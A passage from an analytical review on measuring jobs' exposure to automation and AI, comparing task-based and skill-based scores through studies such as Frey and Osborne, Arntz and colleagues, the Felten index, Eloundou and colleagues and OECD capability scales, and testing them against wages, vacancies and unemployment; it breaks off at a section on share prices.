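Arntz and colleagues began with the finished scores and tried to predict them from what individual workers said about their jobs in the PIAAC survey. PIAAC gave them only broad occupational codes, so a worker might belong to any of several of Frey and Osborne's 702 occupations. They attached every candidate score to the worker and estimated

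$$y_{ij} = \sum_{n} \beta_n x_{in} + \epsilon_{ij},$$

where *y* is candidate score *j* for worker *i*, each *x* is a characteristic of the worker or the job, and each β shows how that characteristic relates to the score. (They used a version that keeps predictions between 0 and 100 percent.) They then gave more weight to the candidates closest to the prediction, estimated the equation again, and repeated this until the weights settled. The final prediction became the worker's own score. Predicted risk was lower for people who cooperated with colleagues or spent time influencing others, and higher for those who sold things, exchanged information or used their fingers and hands.

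Arntz and colleagues took the skill-based scores as given and spread them over workers according to the tasks those workers reported, so any mistake in Frey and Osborne's 70 labels could affect the 9 percent estimate. Researchers usually call this estimate task-based, but nobody rated whether a machine could do any of the tasks.

Nedelkoska and Quintini went back to the labels for the 70 occupations. According to *Who is at risk of automation?* (Temizel, 2020), a thesis that repeats their analysis, they matched the occupations by hand to the detailed codes in the Canadian part of PIAAC. That sample had more than 26,000 respondents, while the next largest national sample had about 9,500. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a model that predicts a yes-or-no label from a weighted sum, and applied it to workers in the other countries. The model used answers to ten questions about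 how often people use their hands or fingers with skill, solve simple and complex problems, teach, advise, plan for others, share information, negotiate, influence people and sell.

These questions are incomplete proxies for Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks, because PIAAC has no question about caring for others or about cramped work spaces. Quintini (2019), in the conference slides *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, warns of a possible overestimate "at low end". The missing question about care could produce one, since many care workers have little formal education, and a model without data on caring may score them like other low-skilled workers.

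Temizel also got 14 percent across 33 countries and 10 percent for the United States. This agreement supports Nedelkoska and Quintini's calculation but does not test the 2013 labels, which both studies used.

Nedelkoska and Quintini kept the bottleneck skills but used data on individual workers, and their American figure still fell to 10 percent, one point above that of Arntz and colleagues. Most of the fall from 47 percent therefore appears without switching from skills to tasks, so the fall alone is not evidence that tasks are a better guide than skills.

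The two worker-level studies do not clearly differ in what they measured. Both cover selling, influencing people, sharing information and using one's hands, which one study classifies as tasks and the other as skills used at work. In Acemoglu and Autor's terms, a question about how often someone negotiates measures an activity, not how well the person can do it.

We also can't attribute the whole fall to real differences between workers, because a regression pulls its predictions toward the average, and does so more strongly the less its variables explain. Suppose half of all workers are in occupations that score 0.95 and half are in occupations that score 0.05, so that 50 percent are above 0.7. In an ordinary linear regression, the variance of the predictions equals the variance of the original scores times the share of it that the regression explains. If the survey answers explain a quarter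 of the variance and the predictions follow a bell curve, about 19 percent of workers will be above 0.7. If they explain a tenth, about 8 percent will be. The share would fall this way even if everyone in an occupation did the same work and the survey merely measured it badly.

When Arntz and colleagues assigned Frey and Osborne's occupation scores to American workers, most jobs were near one extreme or the other. In their own predictions for the same workers, jobs had moved toward the middle from both ends. Both real variation in tasks and noisy answers would have this effect, and we can't tell from the 9 percent figure how much each contributed. To test tasks against skills, someone would have to keep the workers, the labels and the model the same and change only the predictors.

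Any estimate of the share of jobs above a cutoff has this weakness. Henseke and colleagues had nine language models rate the same activities for the same British workers, with the same weights. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent depending on the model. The rankings of the jobs were much more similar, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. Two studies can therefore report very different percentages of jobs at high risk while largely agreeing on which jobs are most exposed.

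### Other countries and later years

Differences between workers matter even more when researchers apply descriptions of American occupations abroad. Before 2016, several researchers gave Frey and Osborne's scores to workers in the matching occupations in other countries, which put 35 percent of Finnish jobs and 59 percent of German jobs at risk. Arntz and colleagues estimated 12 percent for Germany. Their lowest figure was 6 percent, in South Korea and Estonia. Differences in the mix of occupations explained little of the gap between most countries and the United States.

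*Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2025) uses the worker-level version of the Felten index, which has a correlation of 0.91 with the original across broad American occupations. Workers in low-income countries score about 0.8 of an American standard deviation below those in high-income countries. Differences in what people in the same occupation do account for about 78 percent of the variation in exposure between countries, and differences in the mix of occupations account for the other 22 percent. Earlier studies that gave an occupation the same score in every country therefore overstated exposure in poorer ones.

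Quintini found that, in the countries PIAAC covers, differences within occupations mattered as much for automation risk as differences between them. An occupational score therefore still leaves out a large share of the variation. The higher figure from Lewandowski and colleagues may reflect their wider range of countries. Office clerks in Norway and Germany probably use equipment more like each other's than like that of clerks in a country where many offices lack computers.

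However, their index relies heavily on questions about computers. They use 18 survey questions to estimate 35 O*NET abilities, and the question about e-mail helps estimate most of them, even arm-hand steadiness. They report that the intensity of computer use explains 24 to 45 percent of the global variation in exposure. Some of that connection may come from how they built the index.

An occupation's description can also go out of date as the work changes. If software has already taken over a task that the description still lists, the score will include work that nobody does any more and will be too high. If people now do more computer work than the description shows, a score for exposure to AI will probably be too low.

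Researchers disagree about how much an outdated description of an occupation distorts its score. Lewandowski and colleagues find that exposure in high-income countries has risen since the early 2010s, mainly because the work within occupations changed. A score based on an old description would then understate exposure. Henseke and colleagues find that exposure in Britain rose by 4.5 percentile points between 2017 and 2023–24, almost entirely because more people worked in exposed occupations. Their evidence suggests that using an old description would have caused little error.

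The studies cover different periods and use different measures. The index of Lewandowski and colleagues can rise when e-mail and spreadsheets spread within an occupation, even if the work has otherwise changed little. Henseke and colleagues use one set of ratings for both years, so they can detect a change within an occupation only if workers rate an activity as more or less important than before. A bookkeeper who called calculation essential in both 2017 and 2023 would show no change, even if software had begun to do all the calculation.

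## When do skills predict automatability after all?

Many of the errors described so far come from how researchers measured and combined skills, so a better skill-based score could avoid some of them. Skills also have advantages over a list of tasks.

### The case for skills

A task-based score covers only work that somebody has already described. If a firm starts asking its bookkeepers to check payment reminders that an AI system has drafted, someone who rates O*NET's tasks can't rate this one until the database adds it. In the meantime, someone who knows how well machines read, calculate and judge tone can estimate whether the task can be automated.

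This argument has become stronger as machines have become more general. A welding robot's skill is useful only for welding, but better reasoning may improve a language model's performance on thousands of tasks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tested 15 language models and found that groups of abilities improved together. Larger models mainly had more knowledge. Models that work through a problem in writing before answering were better at quantitative and logical reasoning and, more surprisingly, at understanding people's minds. If AI progresses in this way, ratings of abilities are a natural way to record its progress.

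Skills also help predict what displaced workers could do next. In Acemoglu and Autor's model, how much wages fall depends on which other tasks displaced workers can move to. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) had to include skill formation in their task-based model of the labor market to study whether workers can move to related occupations and how quickly they can retrain. This is a good reason to collect data on skills, but it concerns what happens to people after a machine takes over a task, not whether the machine can do it.

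### Predicting experts' ratings

Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019), in *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, tested how well skills predict expert opinion about tasks. Their survey of 156 AI specialists covered the five most important tasks in each of 70 occupations. The 4,599 ratings ran from 1, "not automatable today", to 4, "completely automatable today". They combined the ratings for each task, giving more weight to experts who tended to agree with the others. They then grouped the tasks into O*NET's detailed work activities, which gave them scores for 314 activities, and used these to predict scores for the other 1,753.

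As predictors, Duckworth and colleagues used 120 O*NET ratings, covering 35 skills, 52 abilities and 33 areas of knowledge. O*NET doesn't rate the skills that a single task requires, so they gave each task the ratings of its whole occupation. An activity's ratings are then a weighted average,

$$x_w = \sum_{t \in w} \omega_{t,w}\, x_{o(t)} ,$$

where *x_o(t)* is the list of 120 ratings for the occupation that task *t* belongs to, and the weights ω depend on how important the task is.

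Their best model was a Gaussian process, the method Frey and Osborne had used, adapted to ordered ratings. They counted a prediction as accurate if it fell within half a point of the experts' combined score.

| Method | Accurate predictions |
|---|---|
| Gaussian process for ordered ratings | 64.5% |
| Neural network | 60.4% |
| Same average score for every activity | 57.5% |
| Random forest | 51.7% |
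| Ordinal regression | 45.1% |
| Random guesses in proportion to the scores | 37.4% |

Using the 120 ratings therefore improved accuracy by only seven percentage points over giving every activity the average score. Two of the methods that used the ratings did worse than this baseline.

The strongest predictors of high automatability were telecommunications and clerical work, which O*NET classes as knowledge, followed by wrist-finger speed and number facility, which are abilities. The strongest predictors of low automatability were installation, programming and technology design, which are skills. Duckworth and colleagues remarked that the experts they surveyed were either relatively safe from automation or mistaken about their own work. Now that language models write code, it looks more likely that they were mistaken, at least about programming.

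Some of the model's mistakes probably come from giving tasks the skill ratings of whole occupations. The experts gave "maintain student records" a score of 3.5, but the model predicted 1.55. Teachers do much of this record-keeping, so the activity gets teachers' skill ratings, although it requires few of their skills. The model also predicted 2.55 for "process customer bills or payments", although the experts had given it a 4 and firms had already automated it. The predictions might have been considerably better with skill ratings for each task.

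Even very accurate predictions would not have shown that skills determine what machines can do. An expert who has never worked in a restaurant may reason that clearing tables takes dexterity, which robots lack, and so rate the task 1. A model built on skills would then predict the rating well, even if the expert was wrong. Duckworth and colleagues list a comparison with activities that firms have already automated as future work.

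They also looked at groups of activities that scored high on the same skills but differed in automatability. The differences seemed to depend on whether the activity was standardized and had a clear measure of success, and on how many people's goals it had to satisfy. They present this as a hypothesis. If it is right, properties of the task still help predict automatability even when the skills are known.

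### Predicting patents and news reports

Josten and Lordan judged automatability from patents and news rather than by asking experts. They took 216 occupations that an earlier measure had classed as not automatable and searched Google Patents and Google News for each occupation's name together with "robot", "automation" or "artificial intelligence". They counted occupations with enough results as newly automatable, in full or in part, then matched this classification to European labor force surveys from 2013 to 2016 and to O*NET's ratings. They used Lasso, a form of regression that shrinks coefficients and drops the least useful variables, to find the best predictors of automatability.

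The abilities explained 97 percent of the variation in the classification, and the skills explained 84 percent. Three broad factors for dealing with people, abstract thinking and physical work explained 42 percent. Josten and Lordan concluded that abstract thinking protects a job best, and that dealing with people helps when combined with abstract thinking.

The 97 percent is much less impressive than it looks. The regression has 2.7 million observations, but everyone in an occupation has the same automatability classification and the same ability ratings, so the effective sample size is the number of occupational groups. The surveys use three-digit occupation codes. The international classification has about 130 of these, and Josten and Lordan left out the jobs already classed as automatable. The regression kept 39 abilities. Across 130 groups of equal size, 39 variables unrelated to automation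 would on average explain about 30 percent of the variation, and with fewer groups they would explain more. A better test would be to predict the automatability of occupations not used to fit the regression, as Duckworth and colleagues did with activities.

Patents and news reports show where inventors and journalists see a use for machines, which is not the same as what machines can do. An ability's coefficient describes the jobs that require the ability, not whether a machine has it. Speech recognition came out as "unlikely to be automated", although software was already transcribing speech. Jobs that depend on listening to people had probably attracted few patents for reasons other than the limits of the technology.

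If skills had a stable relationship with automatability, the same skills should make a job safer in both studies. Of the 50 strongest predictors that Duckworth and colleagues list, 26 are skills and abilities that Josten and Lordan also kept in their regressions. The effect has the same direction in both studies for 13 of them and opposite directions for the other 13.

| Skill or ability | Duckworth and colleagues | Josten and Lordan |
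|---|---|---|
| Finger dexterity | More automatable | More automatable |
| Coordination | Less automatable | Less automatable |
| Technology design | Less automatable | Less automatable |
| Arm-hand steadiness | More automatable | Less automatable |
| Number facility | More automatable | Less automatable |
| Negotiation | Less automatable | More automatable |
| Installation | Less automatable | More automatable |

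Some disagreement between the studies is to be expected because they cover different jobs and measure different things. O*NET's ratings are also so closely correlated that a small change in the data can reverse a coefficient's sign. A whole profile of skills may still predict automatability fairly well, but neither study is a good basis for telling a worker that any particular skill is safe.

### Rating what each task demands

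The best evidence for skills comes from research on AI systems rather than jobs. Zhou and colleagues took 16,108 questions from existing tests of AI and had a language model rate what each one demands on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding other minds. A system's results on these questions give its level on each scale. If a system's levels on four scales are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question demands (0, 4, 1, 0), the system will probably fail, because the question demands level 4 on the second scale and the system has only level 2.

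Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical model on the demand ratings to predict whether a system would answer a question correctly. It predicted better than models that used only the text of the question, especially on new tasks and new tests. Defenders of skill-based scores have this kind of prediction in mind, and Zhou and colleagues checked it against the systems' actual answers.

Much of the design's success probably comes from how it differs from an ordinary skill-based score. Each question has its own ratings, while O*NET has one set for a whole occupation. The machine's levels come from its performance, not from opinion. Some of the scales record how unusual a question is, how much work it bundles together and how easily one could guess the answer, none of which are skills. Zhou and colleagues expected these scales to account for an important part of how predictable the systems are.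 The test questions have answers that someone can grade, so the result may not carry over to tasks like calming an angry supplier or taking cash to the bank.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) apply a similar method to jobs in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*. They profiled six AI systems on 18 cognitive capabilities and asked 410 employees in six fields how much each capability matters to their work. They argue that people know what their own work requires much better than they know what an AI system can do, and that the requirements change more slowly than the systems. A firm could then keep its description of the work and update only the AI system's profile when a new model comes out.

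They also explain why existing lists of skills may not suit machines. O*NET mostly lists skills that distinguish one adult from another, because employers can assume the rest. For example, employers don't ask applicants for clerical jobs whether they can make sense of a cluttered room. But an AI system that writes excellent reports may lack an ability that every applicant has, and if the list omits that ability, the score won't account for it.

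However, Prunty and colleagues could not rate the demands of each workplace task as Zhou and colleagues did for test questions. They asked employees only how important each capability was, so their scores don't show whether a system reaches the level a task needs. They recommend using the scores to choose what to try out first. Employees in different fields also named much the same core capabilities. If most work needs the same capabilities, a capability profile will not distinguish one job from another very well.

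### The OECD's changes of direction

The OECD's project on AI and the future of skills has tried both approaches. It began by asking experts how AI would do on tests of general skills such as literacy and numeracy. In 2022 it turned to the practical tests people take to qualify for an occupation, because success on a test of general ability is a poor guide to performance in real work. The OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes two pilot studies with 12 experts and 13 tasks from six occupations, such as giving a manicure, machining a metal part and nursing a patient.

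In the first pilot, the experts rated how confident they were that AI could do each of 13 whole tasks. A majority thought it could do four of them and could not do five, and there was no majority on the other four. One expert's average confidence was 30 percent and another's was 73 percent. Much of the difficulty came from vague task descriptions. One task was to make a three-dimensional computer model, but the experts didn't know whether it was of a cup or a car. They also had to guess how orderly the workplace was and whether the AI was a general-purpose system or one that engineers had built for the task. Tasks with short descriptions mostly got higher ratings, either because they were simpler or only sounded simpler.

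In the second pilot, the OECD returned to rating capabilities but kept the tasks. For nine of the tasks, the experts rated AI on each capability the task needed, then rated how much of that capability a person would need. The OECD hoped this would help them look past the details of the workplace. Instead, many were unsure whether to rate a capability such as dexterity in general or only for the task, and they found the capability categories vague. The share of capabilities in which AI matched the human requirement did not always agree with the experts' earlier confidence that AI could do the whole task. The OECD acknowledged that AI might have most of the capabilities a task needs and still be unable to do it.

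These pilots show that rating tasks doesn't easily fix the faults of skill-based scores. A computer science expert may know little about hairdressing, and a task can be as ambiguous as a skill.

By 2025 the project had returned to capabilities. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* gives three reasons. An economy has thousands or tens of thousands of tasks, too many for a policymaker to follow, but there are only a few basic capabilities. One task may need several capabilities in which AI is progressing at different speeds. Human abilities change little, so a scale based on them stays useful while AI improves. These are good reasons to describe AI's progress by capability, but they mostly concern clarity and stability, and they don't show that capabilities predict which tasks machines can do.

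A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing specialists developed the nine five-level scales. In ratings that the group completed in November 2024, the OECD placed AI between levels 2 and 3. Each rating describes the best that any system can do on that scale, and the OECD warns that it may be hard to combine the abilities of narrow systems in a general one. An occupation that needs both conversation and dexterity could therefore look exposed because one system can talk and another can grip, even if no single system can do both.

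The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* listed keeping the scales up to date and linking them to work as the project's priorities for 2026. The exposure measure the OECD published in May links the scales to about 900 occupations. For bookkeeping clerks, the gap between the capabilities their job requires and those of current AI is at or near zero, as Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports. The measure can also be used to project how exposure would change as AI improves. If AI's cognitive capabilities rose by one level, high exposure would spread from clerical work to computing, mathematics, business and finance, and parts of management. To make the same projection with a task-based score, someone would have to rate the tasks again for a machine that doesn't exist yet.

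### Skill scales inside task measures

The choice between tasks and skills is also less clear in the data than in the theory, because some standard measures of tasks consist partly of ratings of workers' abilities. For their 2003 paper on routine tasks, Autor, Levy and Murnane used five scales from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, the US government's predecessor to O*NET:

| Kind of task | Scale used to measure it | What the scale rates |
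|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | Mathematics | Level of education the work requires |
| Nonroutine interactive | Direction, control and planning | Temperament |
| Routine cognitive | Setting limits, tolerances or standards | Temperament |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | Aptitude |
| Nonroutine manual | Eye-hand-foot coordination | Aptitude |

The *Dictionary* used "temperament" to mean the kinds of work situation a worker must be able to adapt to, so the two temperament scales come fairly close to describing tasks, unlike the two aptitudes.

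Acemoglu and Autor used newer scales from O*NET in their data appendix. Most describe work activities or working conditions, such as analyzing data or repeating the same tasks. But their measure of nonroutine physical work averages four scales, two of which measure abilities (manual dexterity and spatial orientation). Acemoglu and Autor therefore measure some tasks partly by the abilities they require, even though they insist on separating tasks from skills.

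Other economists call such measures skills rather than tasks. In *The Nature of Technological Change 1960-2016*, Cavounidis, Dicandia and colleagues treat finger dexterity and routine cognitive work as skills, and conclude that workers' productivity in both grew rapidly. The earlier measure of automatability used occupational ratings similar to Josten and Lordan's predictors, so the two would have been related by construction. Josten and Lordan saw that this overlap could distort their results and left out the jobs that the measure had classed as automatable.

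O*NET's ability ratings are also, to some extent, summaries of tasks, because its analysts judge an occupation's abilities partly from its work activities.

This overlap gives defenders of skills a fair point. Economists often cite the decline of routine jobs as a success for the task approach, but where they identified routine manual work by finger dexterity, they were predicting from an ability rating. However, Autor, Levy and Murnane used finger dexterity as a sign of work that machines could take over, while ten years later Frey and Osborne used it as a sign of work that machines could not do. Both choices were reasonable, because workers need dexterity for both kinds of work. The rating predicts automation only as long as most jobs that need dexterity use it for the same kind of task.

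### When skills are a fair proxy

Skills are most likely to predict automatability well when researchers know what each task demands and have tested the machine on other tasks with the same demands. Zhou and colleagues came close to meeting both conditions for written questions. O*NET's ratings fall well short of them, and there are far fewer tests of what machines can do in physical work.

The list of skills also has to suit the machine. It should include abilities that employers take for granted in people. Researchers also need to add properties of the task that affect machines in particular, such as how unusual the task is or whether anyone can check the result. The score is then no longer based purely on skills, but it comes closer to meeting the condition that tasks with the same ratings should be equally hard for a machine.

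For skills to predict automatability, the machine must also do the task in roughly its current form. If a firm can redesign the work, as airlines did with check-in, the machine may not need the skills it lacks. The more a technology depends on such changes, the less we can predict about it from a list of human skills.

How accurate the score has to be depends on its use. A labor ministry deciding which of 900 occupations to study if AI improves by another level can reasonably start with skills, because errors on single tasks may partly cancel out and there are no task ratings for future machines. A firm that wants to know whether software can reconcile its accounts should test the software on last year's accounts.

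## Do task-based scores disagree with skill-based ones, and which fits the evidence?

Task-based and skill-based scores can rank occupations in nearly the same order or in almost unrelated orders. How closely they agree seems to depend mainly on the technology the researchers had in mind and the year they judged it. Several studies have checked both kinds of score against jobs, pay and hiring, and neither kind has fit the evidence consistently better.

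### How do researchers rate tasks directly?

In 2018 Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock scored O*NET's work activities for "suitability for machine learning". Crowd workers filled in a 23-item rubric for each activity. According to Epoch AI, one item was whether it matters that people believe a human produced the result. The answer depends on the activity and its customers, and you could not learn it from O*NET's skill ratings.

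Michael Webb scored tasks by comparing them with patents. He searched for patents that mention AI techniques such as neural networks, took verb-noun pairs from their titles, and looked for the same pairs in O*NET's task descriptions. If many AI patents are about diagnosing disease, a task that involves diagnosing disease gets a high score. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues like this method because patents describe technology that somebody has already developed, but point out that word pairs can miss context.

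The best-known task-based score comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Rock. They asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality, a question Mouchel and colleagues later borrowed. Human annotators and GPT-4 both rated the tasks and largely agreed. The result was that 80 percent of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent have at least half. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, call this the most widely cited estimate of exposure.

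Other researchers look at what people actually ask AI systems to do. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, describe a measure by Massenkoff and McCrory, who matched work-related conversations with Anthropic's Claude to about 18,000 O*NET tasks. If *a* is the share of a task's recorded use in which Claude did the work instead of assisting a person, the task's score is

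$$u_i = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 a_i & \text{if people used Claude for it at least 100 times and Eloundou rated it } \ge \tfrac12 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The average occupation scores only 0.08. The formula's second condition keeps a task at 0 if Eloundou and colleagues rated it 0, however often people use Claude for it, so the measure can never show that their rating was too low.

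### Do the scores agree?

Epoch AI plotted several scores against each other, occupation by occupation, and found little agreement among those designed for AI. The closest pair was the 2018 version of the Felten index, built from abilities, and the suitability rubric, built from activities. Each explained 8 percent of the variation in the other, a correlation of about 0.28. The other pairs of AI scores were uncorrelated. Epoch AI left out the Eloundou score because its data were not yet public.

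In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, Yu (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between the Eloundou score and the 2021 Felten index across 780 occupations. Henseke and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.80 between their index and other scores made for generative AI, and weaker correlations with scores made for other technologies.

| Scores compared | What the researchers rated | Correlation | Source |
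|---|---|---|---|
| Felten (2018) and suitability rubric | Abilities; activities | About 0.28 | Epoch AI |
| Suitability rubric and Webb | Activities; tasks | About 0 | Epoch AI |
| Felten (2021) and Eloundou | Abilities; tasks | 0.83 | Yu |
| Henseke and other generative-AI scores | Activities; mostly tasks | 0.75–0.80 | Henseke and colleagues |

In the table, scores of the same kind do not agree best with each other, as they should if the choice between tasks and skills were the main cause of disagreement. The suitability rubric and Webb's patents both describe what workers do, yet their scores are uncorrelated, while the highest correlation is between a score built from abilities and one built from tasks. Even two versions of the same score can differ a great deal. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) introduces an index of how far AI can augment workers and reports that its correlation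 with the Eloundou score is 0.85 when tasks that need extra software count in full, but only 0.21 when they are given no weight.

The high correlation of 0.83 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly every recent score puts desk work at the top and manual work at the bottom. Suppose two scores agree perfectly about which occupations are desk jobs and which are manual, and on nothing else. If *B* is the variance between the two groups and *W* the variance within them, the same for both scores, their correlation is

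$$r = \frac{B}{B + W}.$$

With *B* = 1 and *W* = 0.2, the correlation is 0.83. Neither score could then be used to check the other's ranking of accountants against lawyers. Real scores may be less extreme, but Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, report that three quarters of the variation in their task-based measure lies between 22 broad occupational groups. Another score with the same proportions could reach a correlation of 0.75 with theirs just by matching it on the group averages.

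A second problem is that both scores depend on O*NET, so if it describes an occupation badly, both are likely to be wrong in the same direction. Yu warns against treating their agreement as if it came from independent sources.

Scores that agree this closely can still lead a researcher to different conclusions. Yu used both to test whether exposed occupations have less dangerous, dirty or monotonous working conditions, and at first found that they do with either score. After Yu allowed for physical demands, education and wages, the estimate with the Eloundou score was −0.10 (95 percent interval −0.21 to 0.02), so there may be no relationship. With the Felten index it was −0.19 (−0.32 to −0.05). A researcher would therefore have reported a relationship using the Felten index alone but not using the Eloundou score alone, although the intervals overlap and Yu did not test the difference.

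### Which occupations change places?

Reporters and mathematicians are among the most exposed occupations in the Eloundou ratings, but Frey and Osborne had put journalism and most scientific work at low risk. Frey and Osborne ranked hand sewers among the occupations most at risk, whereas Eloundou and colleagues treated physical work such as hand sewing as unexposed by definition.

These reversals don't by themselves show that skill-based and task-based scores disagree, because the 2013 question covered whole jobs and equipment of any kind, including robots, while the 2023 question covered only language models and single tasks. A skill-based score for language models would probably also have moved reporters up and hand sewers down.

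Comparing the Felten index with Webb's score shows more clearly how scoring by abilities or by tasks changes the results, since both are about AI and date from about the same time. The Felten index gives education occupations high scores because teaching calls for many cognitive abilities, and survey respondents thought AI was relevant to those. College instructors are near the bottom of Webb's ranking because few inventors had patented AI systems that teach. Farm work, by contrast, is above average in Webb's score because of patents for tasks such as sorting agricultural products, which a machine can do without a farm worker's strength or stamina. The Felten index ranks farm work low because the abilities it requires are mostly physical.

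Neither score is more accurate in both cases. Webb's method correctly identified that machines could sort crops. It missed teaching because inventors had not yet patented much based on language models, and a crowd anticipated later progress better just by judging AI to be relevant to cognitive abilities.

Task-based scores can also contradict each other. Animal scientists have the fifth-highest Eloundou score, 0.78, but are among the lowest-rated occupations on the suitability rubric. The rubric was designed for the machine learning of 2018, which mostly made predictions from large sets of labelled examples. Such predictions may be of little use to someone designing a feeding trial, but a language model can help write up the results.

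### How much do the rater and the definition matter?

A task-based score depends on how the researcher defines exposure. The 2023 Eloundou ratings found that a language model alone could halve the time for 13.5 percent of tasks. For another 41.4 percent, it would also need extra software or the ability to interpret images. Mouchel and colleagues varied the credit that this second group receives and counted the American workers in occupations scoring above 0.5:

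| Credit for tasks that need more than a language model | 2023 ratings (millions of workers) | New ratings (millions of workers) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 45.0 |

The same 2023 task ratings can therefore put anywhere from about 4 to 57 percent of workers in exposed occupations, depending on the credit chosen. They put more workers in exposed occupations than the old ratings do when the credit is 0.25 or less, and fewer when it is 0.5 or more.

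Scores also depend on the rater. Of the seven language models Mouchel and colleagues used, one gave tasks an average score of 0.205, while the other six averaged between 0.288 and 0.369. Lund and colleagues describe a study by Yin and others that reused the 2023 rubric with three newer models and found a 3.6-fold difference between their average scores. The models' scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that combine thinking with physical work.

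Scores also depend on what the rater knows about the job. In one version, Mouchel and colleagues gave the models news and research about AI and facts about the workplace, and had them identify the part of each task that takes the most time. This reduced the number of workers in exposed occupations from 69.0 million to 39.0 million. In the version they also adjusted to match recorded use of Claude, the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 under the 2023 ratings to 0.21, and the score for general pediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. Much of a court reporter's work happens live in a courtroom, which is hard to tell from a task statement about transcribing speech.

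To see which ratings were better, Mouchel and colleagues took tasks that the 2023 ratings had called feasible and checked whether people used Claude for them. They calculated the chance that a score ranks a task with recorded use above one without, where guessing gives 0.5. The 2023 ratings scored 0.543, and the new ones scored between 0.642 and 0.670. The extra information mostly changed how high the scores were and did not improve this ranking. A task can be automatable even if nobody has used Claude for it, so this is evidence about where people find AI useful and only indirectly about what it can do.

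The ranking of occupations changes less than these examples suggest. With half credit, the 2023 ratings and the adjusted new ones have a rank correlation of 0.92. The correlation drops to 0.54 when we count only tasks within reach of a language model alone, so the ranking also depends on the definition.

### Wages and job vacancies

No study seems to have tested two scores against the same outcome when the scores differ only in whether they rate tasks or skills. Some studies have tested existing task-based and skill-based scores together, but those scores also differ in the technology they cover, when they were made and who did the rating. Any of these differences could explain why one score fits better.

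Some of the strongest evidence for the task model comes from *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022), which estimated how much work automation had taken from each of 500 groups of American workers since 1980. The loss was largest for groups that had specialized in routine jobs in industries that automated quickly. The relative decline in these groups' wages accounted for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the wage structure. The 2011 theory predicts this, since the displaced workers lost tasks, not skills. However, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the displacement after it had happened, partly from the fall in labor's share of income in each industry, so their result doesn't show that rating tasks in advance could have predicted it. They also didn't test a skill-based score.

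Acemoglu, Autor, Jonathon Hazell and Restrepo (2022) came closer to testing the scores against each other in a study of online job advertisements from 2010 to 2018. They compared employers whose mix of jobs was more or less exposed to AI, measuring exposure with the Felten index, Webb's patents and the suitability rubric. Under each measure, more exposed employers advertised more jobs requiring AI skills and fewer other jobs. The effects were too small to detect in the employment or wages of whole occupations.

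Epoch AI notes that the findings were less robust with the suitability rubric than with the other two scores. So the ability-based score and one task-based score did about equally well, and the other task-based score, the suitability rubric, did worse. It is a little surprising that scores with so little in common all led to findings in the same direction. Each may capture a different part of what AI was doing in those years.

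### Unemployment

Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, collected monthly records of unemployment benefits from every American state from 2010 to 2020, including each recipient's last occupation. They then measured how much of the variation in unemployment risk across occupations, states and months each score explained. Frey and Osborne's score explained 0.1 percent, while the best single score, from Arntz and colleagues, explained 10.7 percent.

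The comparison shows that the two scores contain different information, but the Arntz score's better result doesn't show that rating tasks works better. People usually call the first score skill-based and the Arntz score task-based, yet the Arntz score involves no ratings of tasks, and Frank and colleagues even classify it as built from skills. It also draws on workers' education, pay and industry, all of which affect who loses a job for reasons unrelated to machines. Education can't fully account for the result, because the share of graduates in an occupation explained only 1.8 percent by itself.

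The same study also compared the task-based suitability rubric and the ability-based 2018 Felten index with changes in the skills that O*NET lists for each occupation. The two scores disagreed. Occupations with high rubric scores changed more than others, while those with high Felten scores changed less. This would favor the rubric if exposed occupations change more, but an occupation could be exposed for years before anyone adopted the technology.

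Combining all the scores worked much better than using any one of them. Lund and colleagues report that, in the version published in 2025, the combination explained 29.8 percent of the variation in unemployment risk, adding 18 percentage points to what education, skills and region already explained. Some of this improvement may have nothing to do with technology, because with a dozen different scores, some combination will tend to pick out seasonal trades such as construction, where unemployment is high anyway.

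Other researchers have also given up looking for the single best score. Steele and Cruz average five scores for people choosing a career. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) treats the Felten index, Webb's score and four sets of task ratings by language models as imperfect measurements of the same thing. This makes sense for estimating how exposed an occupation is, but it doesn't address whether tasks or skills are the better guide.

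### Share prices

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, compared task and skill measures using stock market data. They measured how each company's share price moved with the growth of AI use on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to more than 400 language models. They then averaged the results across the firms and industries that employ each of 649 occupations, and tried to explain the differences between occupations using both kinds of measure.

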